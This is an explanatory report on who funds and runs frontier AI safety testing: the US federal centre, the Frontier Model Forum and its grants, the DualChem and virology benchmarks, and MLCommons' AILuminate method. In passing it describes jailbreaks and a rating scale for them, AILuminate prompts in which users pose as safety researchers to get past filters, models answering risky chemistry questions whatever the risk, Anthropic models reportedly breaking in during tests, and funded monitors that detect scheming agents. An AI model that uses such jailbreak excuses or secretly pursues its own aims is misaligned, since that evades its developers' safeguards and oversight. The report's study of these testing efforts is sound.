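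Common methods save each country from developing its own, and they let one institute rely on another's results. But a government outside the network can still read the published guidance and download Inspect, so the network gives it little reason to pay for testing. Agreements between two countries can offer benefits that outsiders don't get. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would test models jointly, share access to models and exchange staff. The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together that year, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Britain made further agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026. The Australian agreement covers best practice in evaluation and the exchange of research findings. It costs Britain little, but Britain still pays for most of the tests.

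## The US federal AI testing centre: small budget, political control

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. Like AISI, the centre tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot demand access. But it has far less money than AISI, and in 2026 the Trump administration removed one of its directors and stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

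The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to write guidance on managing the risks of advanced models and to test some models itself. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the testing but directed it at threats to national security, and he also gave the centre the job of defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre got a third name in autumn 2026 because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". By 30 September NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new term as its title.

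The centre now has to promote American AI as well as check it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists its intended work for 2027, which includes testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing Chinese models. The list also includes speeding up the adoption of American AI abroad and helping the United States dominate its competitors. A body with both jobs has more reason to publicise the faults of Chinese models than those of American ones. The administration could change the remit without a vote in Congress because no law sets out what the centre must do.

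### Ten million dollars a year

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that was for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, the centre's funding is less protected than that of NIST's AI work as a whole. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

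Gates and Szakal put the centre's current funding slightly higher, at $11 million, and report that the administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. House appropriators proposed slightly less for the laboratories, at $725.4 million.

Other members of Congress want to establish the centre in law, which would also allow it a bigger budget. The House Science Committee approved a bill for this, H.R. 9363, on 25 June 2026 but put off changes to the funding level, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill allows $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, according to the committee's record.

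Accounts differ on why Obernolte withdrew it. According to FedScoop, he said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a House rule stops such bills from allotting an agency more than the appropriators' ceiling, which was $20 million. The same $100 million appears in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. At a hearing in July, Obernolte still thought the centre would need close to $100 million a year.

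| Amount for the centre | Source of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10m a year | Appropriations for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Enacted |
| $15m | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | Temporary |
| $20m a year | H.R. 9363 | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| $28m | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Not enacted |
| $100m | Great American AI Act, and Obernolte's amendment | Draft, and withdrawn |

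Even if H.R. 9363 became law, it would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Congress had enacted no increase by mid-November 2026. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and that extending it would keep most programmes at their 2026 level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the relevant budget, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November.

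Press reports disagree about how much less funding the centre has than its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer says that AISI has almost six times as much, while an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The difference probably arises because Transformer's figure for the centre in 2026, $15 million, includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 5.7 times the centre's $15 million with the loan and 8.6 times the $10 million without it.

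The larger ratio is the better guide to the long run, because the loan covers only two years and the centre may have to repay it out of later budgets. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), the fund's managers have given priority to full repayment since May 2025. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew her amendment to H.R. 9363 on loan repayment.

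Ten million dollars is about 3 cents for each American, while AISI costs about £1 for each Briton. The theory of public goods would predict the opposite, since the United States has five times as many people to protect and is home to most of the frontier developers, so it benefits more and has more reason to pay. It can partly rely on Britain, because American developers get AISI's findings free. The comparison also leaves out whatever American intelligence agencies spend on testing models in secret. But the simplest explanation is that Congress set the figure in 2024 and has not changed it.

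Some of the companies and groups that would benefit from more testing want taxpayers to pay for it. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other signatories, including the software company Workday and a software trade association, urged House appropriators to go beyond the $55 million and the $10 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. These requests may be sincere, but they cost the companies nothing, unlike paying to make up the shortfall themselves.

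### Agreements with five developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with the centre in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

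The agreements let government testers test a model both before and after its release. As with AISI, developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. Some tests take place on classified systems. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security, so the centre can draw on expertise it does not have to pay for.

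The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its three annual appropriations and the full loan total $40 million, so each evaluation cost at most about $1 million on average, even if all of that money went to testing. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for doing so little testing.

The number of evaluations is weak evidence of their quality. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the centre found. The American tests may have been weaker, or the centre may have reported weaknesses that the companies could not publish because the tests were classified. Transformer describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow their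 developers' intentions.

Neither developers nor other parts of the government have to act on what those staff find. The agreements are also hard for outsiders to inspect. In May 2026, the month of the announcement, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason.

### Two directors gone, and no more reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. It might have been reasonable to object to a recent employee of one developer being in charge of testing its rivals, but hostility towards the developer is a much worse reason, because it suggests that a director's job depends on which companies the president's staff like.

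Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The ban may have had exceptions, since a joint assessment by the centre and AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in July. If only Chinese models are exempt, the ban mainly protects American developers from unwelcome publicity.

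On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials and does not name the office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot look for one by comparing its reports with other people's tests.

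Others argue that the new arrangement, by bringing the centre closer to the president, would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. It lacked influence before. Earlier in 2026 the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre played only a marginal role in both decisions. Its staff appear to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and somebody briefed Fall on what the model could do, but a handful of presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders made the decision. Staff who report to the White House might at least take part in the next one.

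The argument about money is weaker. The administration had already asked for $28 million, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July that the centre needed more resources to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. Congress, which controls the budget, has not yet agreed to the increase.

Influence would also have a downside for everyone outside the government, because a private briefing for the president's staff helps only the people who hear it. If the centre gains influence by giving up publication, taxpayers will be funding something closer to a club good, available only to the White House.

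The White House may not use such briefings well either. In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which is to oversee AI policy. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no authority in law, so the centre's staff could be advising a body whose powers are as uncertain as their own.

H.R. 9363 would protect the centre from abolition by a hostile administration, but not necessarily from pressure. The Commerce Department exists to help American business grow, which can conflict with finding an American product unsafe. The bill therefore calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and either move to another office in the department or become a separate agency within it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has secure facilities and a supercomputing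 agreement with AI companies. The Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. All of these options would keep the centre in the executive branch, so moving it would do less for its independence than a legal duty to publish.

### Executive order 14409

Executive order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, creates a separate system for testing what models can do in cyberattacks, with intelligence and security officials in the main role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials design a classified set of tests and a threshold, and a model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If the developer has chosen to take part, the government then asks for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", selected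 companies such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, helps set the threshold and also decides which models have passed it. The federation objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government could keep the questions secret and still have a second body check the results.

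For that job the federation recommends federally funded research and development centres, laboratories that the government finances but outside organisations run. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Many already have secure buildings and suitable staff, paid for through the Defense Department. The federation wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the security agencies.

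The order therefore leaves the centre's role uncertain. Transformer reports that the centre is expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House is preparing, but it does not have the power to decide which models are covered. The administration had not published its August 2026 testing framework when CBS News reported on it in September, so the public could not check what it requires of the centre. The White House Accord, a voluntary pact that six technology companies signed that month, also leaves the centre's role unclear, because the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

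### Sharing the work with companies

A federal laboratory can stretch a small budget by sharing a project with an outside partner, such as a company, through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under the 1986 law that created these agreements, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the partner. The partner can contribute money as well as work. A CRADA suits a centre that has expertise but little cash, as long as the company has its own reasons to cover the rest of the cost.

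In February 2024, NIST used CRADAs to set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations around the new AI Safety Institute. The members were to help with guidelines for testing models, managing their risks and marking AI-generated content. NIST published guidance on these subjects for anyone to use, including a draft on preventing misuse of the most capable models. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the consortium, because members offered advice and NIST wrote the documents. A group of that size can gather opinions cheaply, but each member has little incentive to take on expensive work such as building a test, for the reasons Olson gave.

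The centre's later agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, has a single partner and a specific product. The two announced it in February 2025. The first result, a benchmark called DualChem on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, appeared on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the partners divided the work.

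Scale asked which areas of national security it should start with, and the government chose chemistry. Researchers from Scale and the centre worked together, with the centre contributing its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together, and Scale contributing staff and experience in building tests. Experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models.

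Earlier benchmarks in this field mostly consisted of openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model can learn to refuse. DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is unclear. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since much the same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one. DualChem measures whether the model answers correctly, and whether it recognises the risk and considers it when deciding whether to answer.

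The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Their judgements of a question's seriousness often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

That last finding is the most useful. A high rate of answers proves little by itself, because most people who ask about chemistry mean no harm and answering an ambiguous question is often right. A refusal rate that bears no relation to the risk is harder to defend. The accuracy scores are less informative about danger. Sehwag said the team wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice, but a correct answer on a test does not show that a novice could act on it in a laboratory. Measuring that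 would require comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

The 600 questions are a held-out test set, but Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, did not say who keeps them. Scale must have had a copy to test 30 models, and the centre presumably has one too, since DualChem is meant for government testers.

If Scale still has the questions, it has a conflict of interest. It sells data and testing services to AI companies, and a leak would help those customers score well on a government test. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, also bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no sign of a leak, but DualChem's value depends partly on how well Scale separates this work from the rest of its business, and outsiders cannot check that separation.

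Scale has several reasons to do the work without charging the government. It can tell other customers that the federal government helped to design its test, and it learns early which risks worry officials. It may also win later contracts. Fenkell called the project a possible "blueprint" and said that Scale could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. The centre gets a first benchmark cheaply, but the cost will rise if officials come to depend on Scale for new questions whenever the old ones become too easy or leak.

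The arrangement also affects who may publish. The centre no longer issues its own assessments, but Scale could announce DualChem and its general findings. This gives other developers and buyers some benefit from the work, but it also means that a company with products to sell is describing the results of a joint project while the centre is not. Fenkell said the government must be the one to analyse the results and decide on policy, but unless it publishes its analysis, the public will have only Scale's version.

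NIST is also building some testing capacity of its own. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). If NIST keeps control of that data, it can run these tests without trusting a contractor with the questions.

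## The Frontier Model Forum: what developers fund together

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit organisation through which six American companies pay for shared safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF writes guidance on good practice, supports research and passes warnings between its members, mostly about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Companies join voluntarily, and it has no legal power over them.

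### Six members and three million dollars

In 2024, the FMF's *Membership* page listed three conditions for joining. A company must be able to build frontier models or offer them on a large scale. It must have a safety record, including published guidelines for assessing risks and a review process that can delay a release. It must also take part in the FMF's activities and contribute money for at least three years, so a developer cannot join for one briefing and then stop paying.

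The FMF's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company can therefore trail the leaders by some months and still qualify. xAI, one of the five developers that have testing agreements with the American centre, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese company. The safety condition keeps out companies that want the reputation without doing the work, but it also excludes developers with poor safety records, which probably need the advice most.

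Each member company has one representative on the board, and nobody from outside the companies has a seat. Most of the representatives work on policy or public affairs. The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues, though it has a policy against lobbying.

Members pay fees, and the FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. If the $3 million came entirely from six equal fees, each company paid $500,000. Programmes apparently took 55% of spending in 2024 and 61% in 2025, while administration fell from 42% to 35% and fundraising took the rest. If the FMF spent all its revenue, about $1.1 million went to programmes in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. A high share for administration is normal in such a small organisation, because it needs a director, lawyers and accountants whatever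 its size.

Two of the six members, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since promised far more to a single government project, the new British laboratory for biological security. They promised model credits worth up to £200 million, which at $1.30 to the pound is $260 million, or 87 times the FMF's 2025 revenue. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory may use them over several years. But even if they cost only a tenth of face value and last five years, the two companies would be spending $5.2 million a year, still more than all six members paid the FMF.

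### The AI Safety Fund

Most of the research grants associated with the FMF come from the AI Safety Fund, not from the FMF's own revenue. The four founding companies and philanthropic donors set up the fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research. The philanthropic donors were the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two American foundations, Packard and Patrick J. McGovern. Amazon and Meta are not listed as funders.

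The annual report describes a $12 million fund, while the FMF's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the total as more than $10 million. Neither separates company money from charitable money, so outsiders cannot tell how much the developers themselves were willing to pay. If philanthropy supplied half of the $12 million, for example, the four companies made one-time contributions averaging $1.5 million. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the charitable money added to the companies' contributions or replaced some of them.

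The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000, for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the FMF took over the fund. That November the FMF awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $470,000. It chose them from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

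The fund had invited those proposals in late 2024, so applicants waited about a year for a decision. That is a long time in this field, where AISI's hacking tests went from demanding to nearly useless in less time than that.

The two rounds total $9.2 million, which leaves $2.8 million of the $12 million, minus administrative costs and any smaller grants. In August 2026 the fund's page still contained a promise to spend the "remaining funds" on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, but no mention of new donations. The fund therefore looks like a one-off gift that is running out, which suits a research project with an end date but not tests that need continual replacement.

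The change of administrator also made the fund less independent. Meridian had been an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. Now an association whose board consists of company representatives manages the money for research on those companies' products.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university. They tested practical skill because textbooks already cover the theory, and a novice is more likely to get stuck when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

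Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out openly hazardous material. The original version had 322 questions, according to the FMF's *Latest from the FMF*, with photographs and microscope images made for the test. A question might show a picture of a cell culture, describe what the researcher did and ask what she should change. Because the images were new, they could not have been in a model's training data.

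Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on the test, Chow reported in TIME (*Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*). Models such as ChatGPT and Claude did better, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). The comparison is a little unfair to the virologists, who could ask colleagues for help in a real laboratory. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded a fairer comparison with a $37,000 grant to measure how experts perform when working together (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025).

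As with DualChem, a high score does not show what a novice could do in a laboratory. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's leaders, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), call the link between benchmark scores and real danger an open question. The FMF and Sentinel Bio, another non-profit, paid for an experiment to investigate it. Novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure at biosafety level 2, the level for moderately hazardous organisms. One group has help from a leading AI model and the other has only the internet, so a difference in success rates would show what the model adds. An independent board of biosafety and security experts reviews the results and decides whether and when to make them public.

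SecureBio makes the test available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, whether or not they helped pay for it. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's benchmarks and evaluations in documents about their models or risk policies. Neither Meta nor xAI is among the fund's donors, and xAI does not belong to the FMF. This is free-riding, but keeping xAI away from the test would have made its models less safe without saving the donors any money.

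The test was still in use in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the text-only questions and places Beam among the best performers. By then the full test had shrunk from 322 questions to 279, of which 107 were text-only. Leading models had passed the experts' average by spring 2025, so passing it is no longer informative about a new model. Beam's makers also used a newer, private SecureBio benchmark on human pathogens.

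SecureBio now has other income to maintain its tests. It licenses evaluations to several frontier developers and has a contract with the American centre. It also belongs to a group that will spend three years testing for the European Commission, and will build the virology test into the Commission's own assessments. Developers and charities therefore pooled money to create tests that governments and companies now pay to use. This is a good use of a small fund, though SecureBio now depends partly on income from the companies whose models it tests.

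### Warnings for members only

In March 2025 all the FMF's members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier models. The FMF had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Before that it had tried a more modest approach, alerting the relevant researchers at other companies when Anthropic published ways around model safeguards or OpenAI published a report on misuse.

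The FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories, to which the table adds invented examples.

| Category | What it covers | A possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards or corrupt its training | "This form of words gets our model to write ransomware" |
| Threats | Attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them | "These accounts are probing our servers for a copy of the model" |
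| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | "Our new model can plan a network attack without help" |

Companies have several reasons to tell a rival about a weakness. A trick that defeats one chatbot may well defeat another, so a company that sends a warning can expect useful ones in return. Sending the warning does it little harm once it has fixed its own model. A disaster involving any company's model could also lead to public anger and new laws that affect all of them.

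Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses in their models. A rival could show the weakness to a customer choosing between the two companies, or learn something about how the model works. The FMF warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies will share less if they fear regulators, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The agreement therefore allows recipients to use a warning for only nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations.

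Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts what rivals may discuss. Chris Meserole, the FMF's director, told Congress in June 2026 that companies needed clearer guidance on what they could exchange under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted clarity about when the public could see information that companies voluntarily give the government (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

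The warnings are a club good because only members get them. Secrecy keeps the details of an attack away from people who might copy it, but it also leaves customers of xAI or a Chinese developer exposed to flaws that members already know about. In February 2026 the FMF said it would try sharing warnings with frontier developers outside its membership. It could ask those developers for warnings in return, instead of fees, which would keep the exchange fair and matter more to members than another $500,000.

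The same announcement, the FMF's *Progress Update*, gives the fullest public account of what members have exchanged. It mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Some of the resulting material is too sensitive to publish.

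The FMF did not disclose how many warnings members had sent, whether all six had sent any, or how quickly recipients had acted on them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had already complained in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it was unclear how the agreement worked in practice. So far the only evidence that the agreement has made models safer is the FMF's own statement. Publishing totals and average repair times would let outsiders judge whether the agreement has much effect, and would not help an attacker.

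### A disputed jailbreak

In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model went offline after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak. Both companies had signed the agreement, and jailbreaks are the first kind of weakness it covers. A week later Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that it was still unclear whether what Amazon found was severe, or even a jailbreak. The White House's motives were also unclear. Any information the two companies shared under the agreement did not keep Fable online.

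The episode also showed that FMF members had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, although they had been able to exchange jailbreaks for over a year. Anthropic and the White House reportedly began working on common measures within days. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it published a draft scale that it had developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected security specialists access to its models.

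The FMF published its own version in autumn 2026. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method that combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, how easily people can use it, and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak should get a low rating if it takes an expert weeks to find and yields only a well-known piece of code, and a high rating if it is a sentence that anybody can paste into a chatbot to get help with many kinds of attack.

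The FMF still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Five members supplied supportive quotations for the announcement, and only Meta did not. Unlike the warnings, the rating method is open to everyone, so governments and developers outside the FMF could use it to avoid pulling a model over a trivial flaw. However, the order of events suggests that losing a product prompted this work more than the agreement did.

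Other incidents are weaker evidence of how members use the agreement. For example, the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests fall under the agreement's third category, which includes models acting autonomously. On 10 September, the FMF's *Publications* list contained no statement about the summer's incidents. Members may have exchanged detailed warnings in private, or they may have exchanged none.

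The public should not expect to learn about such failures from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In slides presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, the FMF said it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. It argues for keeping information sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting, since companies would share fewer early warnings if each one triggered a legal duty to report. That argument is fair for minor faults and near misses but weaker for serious incidents, because a law could require a company to report those whether or not it had also told its rivals.

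### Small fees and safe subjects

Critics could argue from these facts that the members pay little and pick subjects that do not embarrass them. The publications list gives some support to the second criticism. By 10 September 2026 it contained 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, many of them about people misusing models for biological or cyber attacks. Those dangers are serious, but someone other than the developer is mainly to blame for them. Judging by the titles, no publication compares the members' models or assesses whether a member kept its own safety promises, and a board of company representatives has little reason to commission either kind of study.

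One brief covers adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's better model without permission. Meserole told Congress that the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. This is a safety problem, and also a commercial one for the members, whose products the copies undercut. He promised not to lobby in his testimony, but he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, one of which the FMF runs, rather than create new ones.

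The charge of choosing subjects that are safe for developers fits the FMF's own writing better than the outside research it has supported. The second round of the AI Safety Fund paid Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming, which is when an AI agent secretly pursues aims of its own. It also paid Morgan State University to compare how people perform cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Either project could produce results that developers would rather not see.

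The best reply to the charge that members pay little is that most of the work takes place inside the companies, at their expense. The FMF notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that each member has published a framework setting out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what extra safeguards it will add if it finds them. The FMF brings together the people who write and apply these rules. Its biology working group, for example, holds regular meetings of company and outside experts, which led to a brief on how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. The companies pay for their employees' time, so it would not appear in the FMF's revenue. The $3 million a year is well spent if it helps six companies make better use of their much larger safety budgets.

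This reply works for guidance and warnings, where the companies already employ the experts and mainly need a reason to talk. It does not cover work that needs pooled money because no single company has enough reason to pay for it, such as a new virology test or a laboratory trial with novices. The fund that supplied that money has little left. Coordination alone also cannot make a reluctant member act, which is one reason some plans call for a stronger industry body.

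Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, launched a different kind of consortium, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026. Its members plan to develop open tools and use them to find, fix and disclose security flaws, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Nvidia's contributions include NOOA, free software that makes AI agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, is also a member.

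Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the alliance also campaigns for regulators to support open models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had just signed an industry letter in favour of such models, but Anthropic had not, so the FMF would struggle to agree a position. Nvidia has less need for agreement because it sells chips to companies that run open models, and it gains if customers trust those models enough to use them. That gain may be large enough for Nvidia to give away safety tools even if nobody else contributes, as in Olson's account of groups with one dominant member.

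## MLCommons: safety benchmarks built by a member consortium

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that builds benchmarks for AI. It became an organisation in 2020, growing out of MLPerf, a group that began comparing the speed of AI computer systems in 2018. MLCommons' *Our Members* puts its membership at more than 125. Members include chip makers, software companies and academics as well as AI developers, so the consortium is much broader than the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, came out in December 2024 and grades named chatbots from Poor to Excellent.

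### Who joins, pays and votes

According to MLCommons' *Get Involved* page, a company with at least 500 employees pays $90,000 to join and $90,000 a year, while one with 10 to 499 employees pays $18,000 to join and $18,000 a year. Academics, individuals and the smallest organisations join free. Fees may be higher now, because the page announces an increase from June 2025.

Company and academic members of MLCommons can vote. Government agencies and non-profits pay as much as companies of the same size and get the same benefits, except a vote. Members can also submit results to MLCommons' benchmarks, which is valuable to a chip maker that wants to advertise a fast product. Anyone can join the safety working group without being a member. This funding model resembles Olson's remedy for free-riding, because companies get a private benefit in return for financing an organisation whose safety grades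 everybody can read.

Volunteers lead the working group's eight strands of work, and the group settles design questions, such as which hazards to test, by consensus. Contractors make most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Board members come from universities and from small and large companies. According to Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings, MLCommons had no employees in 2024 and spent $6.2 million of its $8.2 million on consultants, engineers and similar services.

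### From a prompt to a verdict

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers to written requests. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out the method. It covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
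| Contextual, harmful only in some settings | Sexual content, specialised advice |

A written standard defines unacceptable answers in each category. A chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not encourage one or help someone commit it. It may write a story in which a character urges an accomplice to rob a bank. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the standard requires a disclaimer but does not cover whether the advice is correct.

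MLCommons bought the prompts from outside suppliers. It considered more than 25 organisations, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three. In its call for suppliers, the *AI Risk & Reliability Prompt EOI*, it asked for about 50,000 prompts in each of four languages by October 2024. Toloka, one of the suppliers, had six weeks to do its work. Its experts wrote 200 example prompts to guide other writers and an AI system that generated more.

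The suppliers wrote prompts from the perspective of two imagined users. One asks outright for something harmful. The other knows a little about safety filters and offers an excuse, such as being an AI safety researcher. Neither is a skilled attacker who adapts after each refusal.

MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 per hazard. Developers can use the practice set to find faults. MLCommons publishes a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official set secret and uses it to determine the grades.

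Several AI models judge the answers together, so that no single company's model decides the result. To train some of them, MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers, with three people voting on each. Each judge gives the probabilities that an answer is safe and that it is unsafe. MLCommons measures the judge's uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the two verdicts. A judge that is 95% sure has an entropy of about 0.20, while one that is 55% sure has an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum. Verdicts with low entropy are more often right. MLCommons can make a judge stricter by adjusting the threshold, for example so that it fails answers it rates as only slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe.

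MLCommons tuned its judge models mainly to avoid passing unsafe answers, so they fail many acceptable ones. People check a small sample. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer who knew could use the same judges to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot was not perfectly safe.

### A grade worked through

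A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that the judges call unsafe. MLCommons grades the chatbot mostly by comparing this score with a reference score from small open-weight models. The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best performers with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

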